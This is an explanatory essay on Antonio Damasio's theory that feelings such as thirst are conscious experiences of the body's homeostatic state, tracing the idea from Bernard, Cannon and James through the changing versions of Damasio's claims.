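# Feelings as experienced readouts of the body's homeostatic state

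## What does it mean to call a feeling a readout of the body's state?

According to the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio and his colleagues, feelings such as hunger, thirst, pain and well-being are conscious experiences of how the body is doing. The nervous system continuously maps the body's interior, and the organism experiences the map as good or bad depending on how well its life processes are running. Damasio has worked on versions of this idea since the early 1990s. *The physiology of interoception and its adaptive role in consciousness* (Singer and Damasio, 2025) defines feelings as "conscious experiences that arise from the brain's representation of the body's internal state".

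Calling a feeling a "readout" compares it to the display on an instrument, and the comparison is only partly apt. A fuel gauge has a quantity to measure, a float that moves with it and a dial, and bodily feelings plausibly have counterparts to all three. But a driver looks at the dial, whereas Damasio posits no inner viewer who inspects the body's map. In his account, the subject of the feeling is the organism itself. A gauge also doesn't change the fuel level, while the nervous system lies inside the body that it maps and keeps changing it. Damasio and Damasio (2024) point out in *Sensing, feeling and consciousness* that after an injury, the nervous system produces pain and can also respond chemically in ways that reduce the pain.

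### The regulated interior

The internal milieu consists of the fluids and tissues inside an organism whose chemistry, temperature and pressure must stay within limits for it to live. Homeostasis is the set of processes that keep them there. Billman (2020), in *Homeostasis*, calls it the central unifying concept of physiology. According to *Homeostasis as the Mechanism of Evolution*, it needs a sensor for some condition, an effector that can change that condition, and a negative feedback connection between the two, so that a rise triggers a response that lowers it. A household thermostat has all three. The definition doesn't require a brain, let alone experience, and bacteria and plants regulate themselves without either.

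A set point is the value, or narrow range, around which a system regulates a variable. The term suggests a stored number and a device that compares the blood with it, and physiologists do talk of a "glucostat" or an "osmostat". *Linking the Extended Autonomic System with the Homeostat Theory* describes such devices as metaphors. *Population correlations do not support the existence of set points* disputes that blood calcium and glucose have set points at all. Damasio's account probably doesn't depend on this dispute. It needs some bodily states to be better for survival than others, which is true whether or not any tissue stores a target.

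Interoception is the nervous system's sensing of the body's internal condition, as opposed to exteroception, the sensing of the outside world through sight, hearing, touch, taste and smell. *Gastrointestinal Interoception in Eating Disorders* describes interoception as a moment-by-moment mapping of the body's internal state "across conscious and unconscious levels", so some of it is not felt. A body map is a pattern of neural activity that represents the state of the body's parts and chemistry. Some of these maps, in the brainstem and the cerebral cortex, preserve the layout of the body, so a response can reflect both the size and the location of a disturbance. Valence is how good or bad a feeling is to the person experiencing it, such as the nastiness of nausea or the pleasantness of warmth after cold.

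### Drives, emotions and feelings

In 2013 Damasio and Gil Carvalho set out a terminology that differs from ordinary English usage. An action programme, in their usage, is an innate set of physiological and behavioural responses that corrects or protects the body's state. It can change the viscera and blood (heart rate, hormones), the muscles (a grimace, running away) and thinking (attention narrows, some ideas come more readily). These programmes need no deliberation, though learning can attach them to new objects, such as money or a drug.

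Drives are the action programmes that serve basic needs. They include hunger and thirst, but also libido, play, care of offspring and attachment to mates. Emotions are the action programmes that mostly begin with something a person perceives or recalls, and they include disgust, anger, joy, shame and compassion. A heart attack or a lack of air, however, can trigger fear from inside the body.

A feeling is neither a drive nor an emotion. It is the conscious experience of a body state, including a state that a drive or an emotion has just produced. Four of Damasio and Carvalho's examples show the sequence:

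| Trigger | What the body does | Feeling |
|---|---|---|
| High blood osmolarity | Mouth dries, kidneys save water, irritability and tiredness set in | Thirst |
| Pressure against a sharp object | Limb withdraws, local blood vessels widen, attention goes to the spot | Pain |
| Sight of a bear | Heart and breathing speed up, cortisol and adrenaline rise, sensitivity to pain drops | Fear |
| Bad news | Blood pressure rises, breathing slows, tears come | Sadness |

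The English word "fear" names both the emotion, which is the bodily programme that a bear sets off, and the feeling of undergoing it. "Thirst" and "hunger" have the same double use. The distinction matters in practice because a camera and a heart monitor can record the emotion in a person or a rat, but not whether the person or rat feels afraid.

The terminology also narrows the word "feeling". Seeing red is not a feeling in this sense, and neither is "feeling" that an argument is weak. Sights and sounds lead to feelings by triggering action programmes, and Damasio and Carvalho think any pleasantness a sight seems to have comes from the body's response to it.

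Damasio's later papers focus mainly on homeostatic feelings, which reflect the state of life regulation without an intervening emotion. His older term "primordial feelings" covers many of the same feelings. Singer and Damasio count hunger, thirst, oxygen shortage and fever among the negative homeostatic feelings, and satiety and well-being among the positive. They treat the feeling of an emotion such as fear as a patterned combination of homeostatic shifts.

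### Thirst, step by step

Thirst suits the account well, because physiologists can measure the blood and the feeling side by side.

When someone goes without water on a warm day, their blood's osmolality rises. Osmolality is the number of dissolved particles per kilogram of water. Damasio and Carvalho use the term osmolarity, which is the number per litre of solution, but the difference hardly matters here. *The sensitivity of the human thirst response to changes in plasma osmolality* (Hughes, Mythen and Montgomery, 2018) gives the normal range for blood plasma as 275 to 295 milliosmoles per kilogram (mOsm/kg). Fluctuations ordinarily stay within 1 to 2 per cent, according to *Neurochemical Aspects of the Role of Thirst in Body Fluid Homeostasis* (Szczepanska-Sadowska, 2025).

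Specialised cells detect the rise. Many of them are in the lamina terminalis, a group of linked forebrain structures, parts of which lack the barrier that elsewhere separates blood from brain tissue. The brain then releases the hormone vasopressin, which makes the kidneys insert water channels into their collecting ducts, so that more water returns to the blood and the urine becomes more concentrated. Nobody feels this response, but signals from the lamina terminalis also reach the anterior cingulate and insular cortex, and *Thirst and Drinking Paradigms* links that relay to the conscious perception of thirst.

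Thirst provides very strong evidence that a feeling can track a bodily variable. Hughes and colleagues pooled 12 trials with 167 participants. In nearly all of them, experimenters infused strong salt solution into a vein for two hours, raising the blood's osmolality by about 20 mOsm/kg, while participants marked their thirst on a line. The researchers fitted a straight line to each person's ratings to find the osmolality at which thirst starts to rise from zero, which averaged 285.2 mOsm/kg. Above that threshold, thirst ratings rose by roughly half a centimetre for every further mOsm/kg. The correlation between thirst and osmolality within individual participants averaged 0.91.

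Thirst does not track the body's state as simply as a gauge would. In one of the trials, mannitol, a sugar alcohol, produced thirst from a similar threshold to salt, but the thirst rose less steeply as osmolality increased, so the feeling does not depend on osmolality alone. The threshold can also change. In one study of pregnancy, it fell from 285.5 to 275.5 mOsm/kg and returned to its starting value by ten weeks after birth. Because 285 is in the middle of the normal range, people get thirsty well before their blood leaves the safe range. Singer and Damasio write that homeostatic feelings emerge with "significant deviations" from physiological balance, which for thirst must include deviations within the safe range.

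Water tastes good to a thirsty person at first and less good as they drink. In *From Thirst to Satiety*, Becker, Flaisch and colleagues (2017) gave thirsty volunteers small amounts of water in a brain scanner, and the volunteers' thirst and their ratings of the water's pleasantness fell together. Damasio and Carvalho describe a loop in which the nervous system maps the restored state and stops the corrective response. But thirst fades early. Szczepanska-Sadowska reports relief within minutes, before the gut has absorbed the water, and in the human imaging work that *The Neurocircuitry of fluid satiation* reviews, thirst-related activity in the anterior cingulate had disappeared by three minutes after people drank their fill. *A learned oral signal drives long-lasting thirst satiation* (Liu, Namkung and colleagues, 2026) traces the early relief to a learned prediction, which counts against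 the view that thirst is a plain report of the blood's present state.

### Corrections that nobody feels

As it does with vasopressin, the body adjusts heart rate, hormone levels, smooth muscle tension and much of its immune activity without any accompanying experience, often using the same kind of neural mapping that Damasio says underlies feelings. Mapping the body is therefore not sufficient for feeling it. Damasio and Carvalho accept this and conclude that body maps may have evolved before feelings.

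They also hypothesise that the size of a disturbance determines whether it is felt or stays silent. A slight disturbance affects few nerve fibres and needs little or no correction. A moderate one affects more and triggers automatic adjustments. A large one affects many fibres, triggers the same adjustments and also becomes conscious, which allows voluntary action. According to *Inputs to Thirst and Drinking during Water Restriction and Rehydration*, such a threshold would be useful because without it, trivial deviations would preoccupy people with thirst and crowd out other behaviour.

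The thirst data fit this picture only loosely. *Dehydration Influences Mood and Cognition* gives older figures, in which vasopressin release begins at 284.7 mOsm/kg and thirst at about 294, so the kidneys start saving water well before a person feels thirsty. Hughes and colleagues found almost no gap, with thresholds of 284.3 and 285.2. Some of the disagreement may come from method, since studies that report a single value for the onset of thirst consistently give higher thresholds than studies that fit a line. Either way, drinking requires a person to find water, and saving water in the kidney does not. Whether a correction is felt may depend more on that difference than on the size of the disturbance.

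### Four claims

Damasio's account joins together several ideas that could be true or false independently:

1. The content of a feeling is a state of the body.
2. The valence of a feeling shows whether regulation is going well.
3. Being felt makes regulation more flexible than mapping alone would.
4. Such feelings are the foundation of consciousness.

The claim about content rests on a parallel with vision. Seeing a cup requires neural maps of its shape and position, and feeling unwell, on this view, requires maps of the viscera and the blood. Damasio and Carvalho extend this even to compassion and admiration, whose dominant content they take to be a condition of the body. It is less clear which condition is felt. Nobody experiences the blood's osmolality as such. A thirsty person notices a dry mouth, some tiredness and a wish for water, and the first two come from the drive rather than from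 the deviation that started it. Singer and Damasio write as if the disturbance itself becomes the feeling, while the 2013 scheme allows the feeling to be of the body's response. These readings differ when the response and the disturbance don't coincide, as when thirst vanishes while the blood is still concentrated.

Damasio and Damasio write that homeostatic feelings tell us "that we are faring well or not so well". Thirst, for example, is unpleasant, and lack of water is bad for the organism. This goes further than saying that feelings report the body's state, because a feeling might do that accurately and be neither pleasant nor unpleasant. Damasio and Damasio list the subtle feelings of breathing and body temperature, which seem close to neutral for much of the day. "Faring well" is also ambiguous between being in a good state and getting better. *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and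 the Free Energy Principle* presents Damasio's view as the second, with pleasure and displeasure registering improving and deteriorating chances of survival. The first mouthful of water is delightful to a parched person, whose state is still bad but about to improve.

The claim about flexibility is meant to explain why feelings exist when so much regulation happens without them. In its modest form, from 2013, feelings compel an animal to attend to its body's condition and help it learn what caused a problem and what ended it, so that it can act earlier next time. Singer and Damasio go further, writing that feelings could not guide adaptive responses unless they were "spontaneously known" to the organism. In *Maybe Consciousness Is Not That Hard*, an essay on Damasio's latest book, Cooperman (2026) gives the strongest version, that homeostatic feelings must be conscious because otherwise we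 could not act on them and would starve or freeze.

That claim looks too strong. An unfelt signal can produce action, as happens in the kidneys, and a sceptic will ask why it could not also produce learning. Damasio's own example in Nautilus' *Does Consciousness Require a Body?* (2026) illustrates the difficulty. He explains that people who are short of oxygen race about and gasp because the brainstem detects the shortage and generates a response that agitates them. The detection and the response already account for the racing about, so it is hard to say what the felt panic adds.

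The last and boldest claim is that consciousness begins with homeostatic feelings. Damasio and Damasio call them the "inaugural" events of consciousness, and Singer and Damasio make them the basis of subjectivity, with perception, reasoning and language built on top. Damasio thinks consciousness comes from the basic processes of staying alive. He told Nautilus that his friend Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, used to insist that it had to come from the cerebral cortex, the most distinguished part of biology.

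"Foundation" could mean that bodily feelings were the first conscious states to evolve, or that every conscious state still depends on them. Damasio holds both views, but the first does not establish the second. Even if hunger was the first experience on Earth, some later animal could see a blue sky without feeling its body at all. Someone could also accept the three other claims in the case of thirst, agreeing that it is an experience of the body, that its unpleasantness tracks a real need, and that feeling it helps people find water, and still think that consciousness as such has some other source.

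## How did physiology's idea of a stable interior become a theory of feeling?

Damasio's account combines two ideas that developed separately in the nineteenth century. Physiologists found that complex animals keep their internal conditions stable, and the American psychologist William James proposed that an emotion is the feeling of a bodily change. For a long time, these ideas were associated with opposing sides of a debate. Walter Cannon, who coined the term "homeostasis" for this internal stability, was also James's leading critic.

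### Bernard's hothouse animals

According to the French physiologist Claude Bernard, an animal lives in two environments, the air or water around it and the liquid around its cells. He called this liquid, chiefly blood plasma and lymph, the *milieu intérieur*, or internal milieu.

Bernard showed the difference in an experiment on a frog numb with cold. He exposed its heart and dipped one leg in tepid water. The frog revived, and it revived just as quickly when he had cut the nerve to that leg, so it did not need to sense the warmth. Its blood picked up heat in the leg and carried it to the heart, which beat faster and roused the rest of the animal.

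As Bechtel and Bich (2024) explain in *Rediscovering Bernard and Cannon*, Bernard's lectures of 1878 distinguished three forms of life. Seeds have latent life. Plants, invertebrates and cold-blooded vertebrates have "oscillating" life, which slows and quickens with outside conditions. A bee, for example, may be too sluggish to sting on a cool morning but able to by noon. Birds and mammals have "free and independent life", because they keep the water, heat, oxygen and nutrient reserves of their internal milieu within limits that suit their cells. Bernard compared such an animal to one that had put itself in a hothouse. Its tissues work much the same in winter as in summer, so it can look for food while a frog lies torpid.

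This freedom takes constant work, which Bernard thought the nervous system coordinated. When he cut a rabbit's spinal cord at the base of the neck, its temperature fell as a cold-blooded animal's would. Bechtel and Bich stress that he wrote of "relative constancy", and that he valued constancy for what it let the animal do.

Bernard also included a feeling, thirst, among the regulating mechanisms. He wrote that when an animal loses water by bleeding or sweating, thirst pushes it to drink, and its kidneys then get rid of any excess. He said thirst depends on the nervous system, but he had no theory of why a shortage of water should feel like anything.

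### Cannon's word for it

Cannon, a physiologist at Harvard, first used the word "homeostasis" in 1926. He defined it at length in a 1929 paper and made it famous with *The Wisdom of the Body* (1932), whose epilogue extended the idea to society. He chose a new word because chemists used "equilibrium" for closed systems in which known forces balance. The body is an open system that takes in food and air, loses heat and water, wears out and repairs itself. Cannon built his term from the Greek for "similar" rather than "same" because he expected the regulated conditions to vary.

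Cannon illustrated the idea with blood sugar, which ordinarily moves between 70 and 130 milligrams per decilitre. Near the top of that range, some sugar spreads into loose connective tissue, and the liver and muscles store some as glycogen. Near the bottom, glycogen turns back into glucose. Serious symptoms appear only at about 45, so he called the range from 45 to 70 a margin of safety. Above 180, sugar overflows into the kidneys.

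Nothing in this scheme compares the blood with a stored target, or set point. Bechtel and Bich trace the emphasis on set points to the cyberneticists of the 1940s, who explained purposeful behaviour in terms of the kind of feedback found in thermostats.

Cannon connected some feelings with the body's interior. In 1912 his student A. L. Washburn swallowed a balloon that recorded his stomach's contractions, and pressed a key whenever he felt a pang of hunger. The pangs came with the contractions. Cannon attributed hunger to these contractions and thirst to a dry mouth and throat. Both explanations were too local (thirst, for example, depends on the concentration of the blood), but they treated a feeling as the perception of a bodily condition, an account Cannon rejected for fear.

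### James subtracts the body from fear

James argued in *What is an Emotion?* (1884) that perceiving something directly causes bodily changes, and that "our feeling of the same changes as they occur IS the emotion". When someone sees a bear, nerve currents immediately run down to the muscles, skin and viscera and change them. Sensory nerves carry signals about those changes to the cerebral cortex, where they combine with the sight of the bear. The person, who until then has merely perceived the bear, now feels afraid. James therefore held that we are afraid because we tremble, reversing the common-sense view that fear comes first and causes the bodily reaction.

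William James limited his thesis to emotions with a distinct bodily expression, such as fear, rage and grief. He left out the quiet pleasure of solving a problem or hearing a harmonious chord, and allowed that some pleasures and pains might belong to "certain forms of nerve-action as such".

James's main argument was a thought experiment. He asked readers to imagine a strong fear and then take away the feeling of the quickened heart, the shallow breathing, the trembling lips, the weak limbs, the goose-flesh and the stirring in the gut. He found that only a cold judgement that the situation was dangerous remained. Similarly, rage without the flushed face and clenched teeth became a judgement that somebody deserved punishment. He thought a disembodied emotion was inconceivable for human beings, though not contradictory in itself.

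This thought experiment is less conclusive than it sounds. James admitted that some people reported a different result. Even for those who agreed with him, it may show only that bodily sensations are a necessary part of fear, not that they are all of it. James also subtracted more than sensations. From rage he removed both the flushed face and the "impulse to vigorous action", and a critic could say that the impulse was the emotion.

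James also drew on observations. A friend's attacks of dread stopped once he managed to breathe deeply and hold himself upright. James also noted that sobbing makes grief worse and whistling keeps up courage. He said his theory would be refuted by a patient who had no bodily sensation but still felt strong emotion. The closest case he knew of was a 15-year-old shoemaker's apprentice who showed shame, grief and anger, but nobody had asked the boy what he felt.

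### Cannon's case against James

Cannon had attended James's courses at Harvard, according to the editorial commentary in *La sagesse du corps* (2024), a French edition of *The Wisdom of the Body*. He became interested in emotion while studying how food moves through the gut. He noticed that the movements stopped when his animals became upset, and at first he treated emotion as interference to eliminate. His later quarrel with James's theory of emotion was friendly, and he dedicated *The Wisdom of the Body* to the philosopher Ralph Barton Perry, a defender of that theory.

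Cannon (1927), in *The James-Lange Theory of Emotions*, made five objections to the idea that emotional feeling comes from the viscera. (Carl Lange was a Danish physician who had published a similar theory in 1885, based on the blood vessels alone.)

**Animals cut off from their viscera still behave emotionally.** The physiologist Charles Sherrington had severed the spinal cord and vagus nerves of dogs, which disconnected the brain from the heart, lungs and gut. One dog still showed anger, joy, disgust and fear. Cannon and two colleagues operated on cats to remove the whole sympathetic division of the nervous system, which drives the body's response to excitement. The cats still hissed, growled and bared their teeth at a barking dog, though their hair no longer stood on end.

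This is weak as a refutation of James, because his theory is about feeling, and Cannon conceded that he had "no real basis" for saying whether the animals felt anything. The surgeons had also left some sources of bodily feeling intact. The dogs kept sensation in their heads and shoulders, and the cats kept their vagus nerves. Damasio also argues that a cat can have an emotion, in his sense of the word, even if no signals come back from its viscera.

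**Different emotions involve the same visceral changes.** In both fear and rage, the heart speeds up, blood sugar rises, digestion stops and the pupils widen. Cold, fever, suffocation and low blood sugar produce most of the same changes. Cannon argued that if emotions were feelings of the viscera, all these states should feel alike.

This objection has held up best. *Feelings and the body* traces the argument over distinct bodily patterns from Cannon's time into modern psychophysiology. In 1983, Paul Ekman, Robert Levenson and Wallace Friesen reported that anger warmed people's fingers more than fear did, which suggested that emotions do differ in their bodily patterns. But when Erika Siegel and colleagues pooled 202 studies in 2018, they found that bodily responses varied so much within each emotion that none had a consistent signature. *The varieties of emotional experience* (1994) reviews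 a related problem, the mismatch between the feelings people report and their visceral responses.

James thought that each shade of emotion had a unique pattern across the whole body, muscles included, not just in one or two organs. This is hard to test, because a failure to find the pattern can always mean that nobody measured enough of the body. Damasio has a better reply to part of Cannon's list. Suffocation, chill and low blood sugar may set off the same sympathetic response, but they are different disturbances of the internal milieu, and a nervous system that senses blood gases, temperature and glucose can tell them apart. Fear and rage are harder for him to account for, because they don't arise from separate deficits of this kind.

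Cannon also objected that the viscera are insensitive. Surgeons could cut, crush or burn the gut of a conscious patient without causing discomfort, and people do not feel the spleen contract or the liver work. He added that the nerves to the viscera may contain only a tenth as many sensory fibres as motor ones. Later evidence weakens this objection. About four-fifths of the fibres in the vagus, the main nerve between the viscera and the brain, are sensory, and the gut hurts a great deal when stretched, even though cutting it does not hurt. The objection is also hard to reconcile with Cannon's own work on hunger pangs. He was right that people notice little of what their organs do, but a signal from an organ can affect how someone feels overall even if that person cannot tell where it comes from.

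Cannon argued that the viscera respond too slowly to be the source of emotion. Smooth muscle takes roughly a quarter of a second to nearly a second to begin contracting, salivary glands take two to four seconds, and the stomach's glands take about six minutes. Yet people in one experiment had reacted to pictures of men and women within 0.8 seconds. Cannon's figures rule out the stomach's glands as the source of a sudden fright, but not the skeletal muscles, which respond almost at once. They also leave open whether an initial liking for a picture is an emotion in James's sense, since James might well have called it a judgement. A feeling of dread that builds over several seconds poses no difficulty for his theory.

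**Producing the bodily changes of an emotion usually does not produce the emotion.** Gregorio Marañón, a Spanish physician, injected people with adrenaline. They reported palpitations, trembling, a tight throat and a dry mouth, and some said they felt "as if afraid" or as if they were about to weep, yet remained calm. A smaller number had a real emotion, usually sorrow, and Marañón had first talked with some of them about sick children or dead parents.

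James had already given an answer in 1884, when he argued that an emotion alters so many parts of the body that an imitation of it will be "hollow", like a faked sneeze. Adrenaline reproduces only some of the bodily changes of fear. In 1962 the psychologists Stanley Schachter and Jerome Singer concluded instead from their own adrenaline experiment that bodily arousal sets an emotion's intensity, while the person's reading of the situation determines which emotion it is. For Damasio, the most telling part of Marañón's evidence may be that the injected volunteers, though not afraid, also reported malaise and weakness, a detail Cannon passed over. Damasio counts malaise as a homeostatic feeling.

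Cannon had further evidence from patients with damage to one side of the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. A pinprick, a warm test tube or a piece of music could cause much stronger feelings on one side of the body than the other. The heart cannot beat faster on one side, so he concluded that the difference must arise in the brain. He also described patients who laughed hard without feeling amused. These cases are evidence against the view that the strength of a feeling depends only on the strength of the bodily change.

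Cannon proposed that the thalamus adds emotional quality to sensation. In his account, when thalamic cells discharge, they drive the muscles and viscera and simultaneously send signals to the cortex, so the bodily change and the feeling arise together and neither causes the other. He relied partly on cats without a cerebral cortex, which showed "sham rage". His student Philip Bard found that the rage stopped only after he removed the lower rear part of the thalamic region. Later researchers shifted much of the thalamus's proposed role in emotion to the neighbouring hypothalamus, but Cannon was right that centres below the cortex organise emotional behaviour.

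In the 1927 paper, Cannon also separated regulation from feeling almost completely. He wrote that the value of the visceral processes is "not to add richness and flavor to experience" but to keep conditions inside the body steady. Damasio holds that they do both, and that their role in regulation explains what they add to experience.

### What Damasio changed

*Descartes' Error* (1994), Damasio's first book for general readers, revived James's theory in an altered form. James had used the word "emotion" for the feeling of bodily changes, but Damasio separated emotion from feeling. This distinction splits the dispute over Sherrington's dogs into two questions, one about behaviour and one about experience. Damasio also allowed for more thought before an emotion starts. James's examples are mostly reflexes, in which a bear or a precipice triggers bodily changes directly, whereas Damasio gave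 a large role to emotions that people acquire through experience and trigger by thinking about a situation.

Damasio also broadened James's account of the body, which covered muscles, skin and viscera, by adding the chemistry of the internal milieu. Information about that chemistry reaches the brain through the bloodstream as well as along nerves. James thought the ordinary sensory areas of the cortex were enough to explain emotion, but Damasio came to argue in his later work that feeling begins in the brainstem, which both receives signals from the body and helps to regulate it. Placing the origin of feeling below the cortex brought him closer to Cannon than to James.

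The addition of the internal milieu matters most for his theory. James could explain why fear has a bodily character but said little about why it is unpleasant. Goose-flesh and a pounding heart accompany the thrill of music as well as fear. Bernard and Cannon offer a standard that James lacked, which is how well placed the body is to stay alive. Experiments are needed to show whether feelings follow that standard.

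### The as-if body loop

Damasio answered the complaint that the body is too slow with his most debatable change, a second route to feeling that bypasses the body. In the first route, the body loop, the brain changes the body, and signals from the changed body alter the brain's body maps. In the second, the as-if body loop, the regions that trigger emotions, such as the amygdala and the prefrontal cortex, act directly on the body maps, which take on the pattern they would have had if the body had changed. Someone who hears about a horrible injury and feels a twinge may be using this second route. Damasio thought the brain learns such shortcuts from repeated experience of real bodily changes, and he doubted that the resulting feelings are quite the same as those produced through the body loop.

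James had come close to this. He said an emotion may consist of the "idea" of its bodily symptoms, and gave the example of a person who once fainted at the sight of blood and now dreads the preparations for surgery. But in his example the idea soon brings on the symptoms. In a footnote he also considered whether we feel bodily changes through the brain's outgoing commands, before the body has responded, and decided that the evidence favoured signals coming back from the organs.

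Damasio's as-if loop closely resembles Cannon's scheme in that a central region can produce a feeling without waiting for the viscera. But in Cannon's scheme the signal carries an emotional quality that originates in the thalamus, while in Damasio's it carries a simulated state of the body.

The as-if loop answers the objection about speed and helps explain feelings that survive the loss of bodily signals. But James had described the kind of patient who would prove him wrong, and the theory with this loop added is much harder to refute. The body loop explains a feeling that follows a bodily change, and the as-if loop can explain one that occurs without it.

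The as-if loop also weakens the link between feeling and the living body, because an as-if feeling doesn't need the body to change at that moment. The feeling is still about the body, and it may depend on the body's past if the brain can only simulate states it has previously sensed. But it isn't a readout, since a map that shows a racing heart while the heart beats slowly misrepresents the body's present state. This matters less for a twinge of sympathy than for thirst, because an animal that could simulate a full drink whenever it liked would be in danger.

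The historical kind of dependence is testable in principle. If the brain learns its as-if patterns from the body, a person who had never received bodily signals should lack the feelings those patterns simulate. If the patterns are innate, that person might have all of those feelings, and it would be much less clear why feeling needs a body.

### Prinz and Denton

In *Gut Reactions* (2004), the philosopher Jesse Prinz defended James against a different complaint, that a perception of one's own heartbeat cannot be about anything in the world, whereas fear is about danger and sadness is about loss. Prinz replied that a state can register one thing and represent another. A smoke alarm responds to particles in its chamber, but its function is to detect fire. Similarly, fear registers bodily changes but represents danger, because danger reliably causes those changes and fear has the function of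 detecting it. He called emotions "embodied appraisals".

This helps Damasio's account, in which feelings are mainly about the body and it isn't obvious how they could also be about something outside it, such as a bear. But Prinz explained the goodness or badness of an emotion by adding a separate inner signal, which amounts to a command for more or less of the same, rather than by deriving it from homeostasis. The philosopher John Deigh has objected that both men have strayed from James, who wanted to get rid of the older theories in which emotions represent the world and motivate action. Deigh argues that James's modern followers have put those roles back.

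The Australian physiologist Derek Denton spent much of his career studying thirst and the appetite for salt. In *The Primordial Emotions* (2006), he argued that consciousness began with urgent states of this kind, including hunger for air, hunger for food and pain. A. D. Craig, best known for his work on the insula, called similar states "homeostatic emotions". In Damasio's terms, Denton's examples are drives together with the feelings they produce. Denton did not separate the two, because he thought a primordial emotion consists of an overpowering sensation and a compelling intention to act on it. Damasio's similarly named "primordial feelings" continue quietly in the background whenever a person is awake, whereas Denton's primordial emotions take over when the body runs short of something vital.

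## What exactly does Damasio claim, and how has the claim changed?

In 1999, Damasio thought people could have feelings without being conscious of them. By 2021 he was writing that all feelings are conscious. A year later he and his wife, the neuroscientist Hanna Damasio, proposed that homeostatic feelings were the first conscious events in evolution. He has always held that feelings depend on maps of the body, but his view of how much of consciousness feelings explain has changed the most.

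### Three levels in 1999

*The Feeling of What Happens* (1999) described consciousness as built in layers. The lowest is the protoself, a set of neural patterns that map the body's physical state from moment to moment. The protoself is unconscious and isn't a self in the ordinary sense.

Core consciousness arises when something changes the protoself and the brain represents the change together with its cause. Suppose a dog barks behind someone, and their heart speeds up and their muscles tense, so the protoself changes. Once the brain connects this change with the bark, the person has a wordless sense that they are hearing something and that it is affecting them. The sense lasts only a moment, and each new object renews it.

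Extended consciousness adds a remembered past and an expected future, so the person may remember a dog that once bit them and decide to cross the road. Damasio separated it from core consciousness partly because of transient global amnesia, in which people lose their recent memories for several hours and cannot plan, but stay awake and attentive.

In this scheme, Damasio distinguished having a feeling from knowing that one has it. He argued that people sometimes notice they are anxious or relaxed and realise that the state began a while ago. In a review of Damasio's 2021 book *Feeling and Knowing. Making Minds Conscious*, the psychologist Lundh (2025) finds this argument rather convincing and is puzzled that Damasio abandoned its conclusion.

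### Feelings move to the centre

In *Self Comes to Mind* (2010), Damasio added that the protoself produces primordial feelings, which are present whenever a person is awake and are "connected to nothing but sheer existence". They don't depend on an object such as a barking dog. He placed their origin in the brainstem, a change that *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle* connects with the findings of Jaak Panksepp, a neuroscientist who studied emotion in animals. Because the body is already felt when the dog barks, core consciousness has less to do than in Damasio's 1999 account, in which the brain had to construct a subject from bodily changes that nobody yet felt.

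*The Strange Order of Things* (2018) tied feelings more closely to the history of life. Damasio called them the "mental expressions of homeostasis" and widened the meaning of homeostasis to fit that description. He also denied that a feeling is a perception of the body in the usual sense, because the perceiver and the thing perceived belong to one organism. Lundh gives the example that nobody feels tired and then finds out that they were wrong. That is true of tiredness as an experience, but people can still be wrong about the state of their body. Thirst, for example, can vanish while the blood is still concentrated.

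*Feeling and Knowing* (2021) arranged the theory as three evolutionary stages. In the first, "being", organisms such as bacteria sense and respond without minds. The second, "feeling", came with nervous systems. The third, "knowing", brought minds that identify their contents as their own. Damasio also gave up the term "extended consciousness". He now thought that the same mechanism makes images conscious whether there is one or a million, so memory and planning extend the mind but not consciousness.

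Lundh noticed that the 2021 book places feelings in the second stage and consciousness in the third, yet also states that all feelings are conscious. In an extract from the book, published by Nautilus as *I Feel, Therefore I Am* (2022), Damasio tries to keep both ideas. He suggests that feeling evolved "just one half step ahead of consciousness" and adds that feelings are useful because they are present in their owner's mind and refer to that owner.

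In *Feelings Are the Source of Consciousness* (2022), Antonio and Hanna Damasio proposed that homeostatic feelings were the first conscious phenomena. They suggested that natural selection favoured these feelings because animals could use the information to guide their own regulation, which earlier organisms had carried out without awareness. *Homeostatic Feelings and the Emergence of Consciousness* (2024), also by the Damasios, names three processes behind consciousness in mammals: the continuous generation of interoceptive feelings, the production of sensory images from a perspective, and the integration of the two.

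Singer and Damasio then divided the mind into a "feeling mind", which consists of homeostatic feelings, and a "modern mind", which contains everything else: perceptions of the outside world and of one's own movements, reflection on them, and language. They attribute the division to different kinds of nerve signalling, slow and graded for the feeling mind, fast and discrete for the modern mind. "Modern" refers to evolutionary age, but the label is a little odd for perception, since even jellyfish use their nerves to catch food and swim.

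Singer and Damasio say that homeostatic feelings are conscious in themselves, but that "consciousness proper" results from combining the subjectivity they provide with the modern mind. An animal that felt hunger but perceived nothing outside itself would therefore be conscious but lack consciousness proper. Such an animal probably doesn't exist, so the problem is mostly one of wording. But using two senses of consciousness makes the theory harder to compare with its rivals, which may be meant to explain only one of them.

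*Natural Intelligence & the Logic of Consciousness*, Damasio's 2026 book, presents consciousness as a natural solution to the problem of regulation in complex, vulnerable organisms. *The Humble Origins of Consciousness* (2026), the Champalimaud Foundation's notes to a podcast interview with Damasio, summarizes the thesis as a reversal in which we are conscious because we feel, rather than the other way round. This also reverses much of Damasio's 1999 scheme, in which people had to be conscious to know they had a feeling.

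The book seems to consolidate the theory more than change it. Cooperman quotes its statement that simple feelings "unequivocally point to an owner", which closely follows a passage from 2021. Damasio told Nautilus that since 2022 he had become clearer about the mechanism and more certain that he was right, citing patients who lost consciousness after brainstem damage. He also now defines intelligence as the efficiency with which people pair feelings with thoughts and memory.

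### How the kinds of feeling relate

Damasio's terms overlap because he introduced them at different times and for different purposes. Homeostatic feelings are now the broad category, primordial feelings are the simplest of them, and emotional feelings arise through an emotion.

If Damasio is right, someone reading in a comfortable chair has a faint feeling of being alive, which is a primordial feeling. When they get hungry, their hunger is a homeostatic feeling, with more definite content. If they then get bad news, their breathing and blood pressure change, and they feel sad. The sadness is an emotional feeling, made up of shifts in the same bodily conditions that homeostatic feelings reflect.

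Damasio has also changed what he means by "primordial". In 2010 he used it for a quiet background that is always present during waking life. In the 2021 extract, he uses it for vague, diffuse feelings like those of the earliest animals with nervous systems, and contrasts them with "mature" feelings, which give a clear image of a pounding heart or a full stomach. Lundh, summarising the same book, counts hunger, thirst and pain as primordial as well. These uses are consistent only if the first feelings in evolution resembled the quietest feelings in people today, which may be true but needs separate evidence.

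### From stability to flourishing

Bernard and Cannon described regulation as keeping conditions inside the body within limits. Damasio also includes in homeostasis the tendency of living things to do more than survive, by storing surplus energy, growing and reproducing. In 2021 he wrote that people feel the robustness of life as "plenitude" and "flourishing".

The wider definition is needed because Damasio counts desire among the homeostatic feelings, even though a lack of sex doesn't make anyone's blood chemistry dangerous. Damasio and Damasio also include sex and "the right kind of love", along with food and drink, in their list of what an organism may lack, and a theory confined to the limits of survival could explain little about a longing for love.

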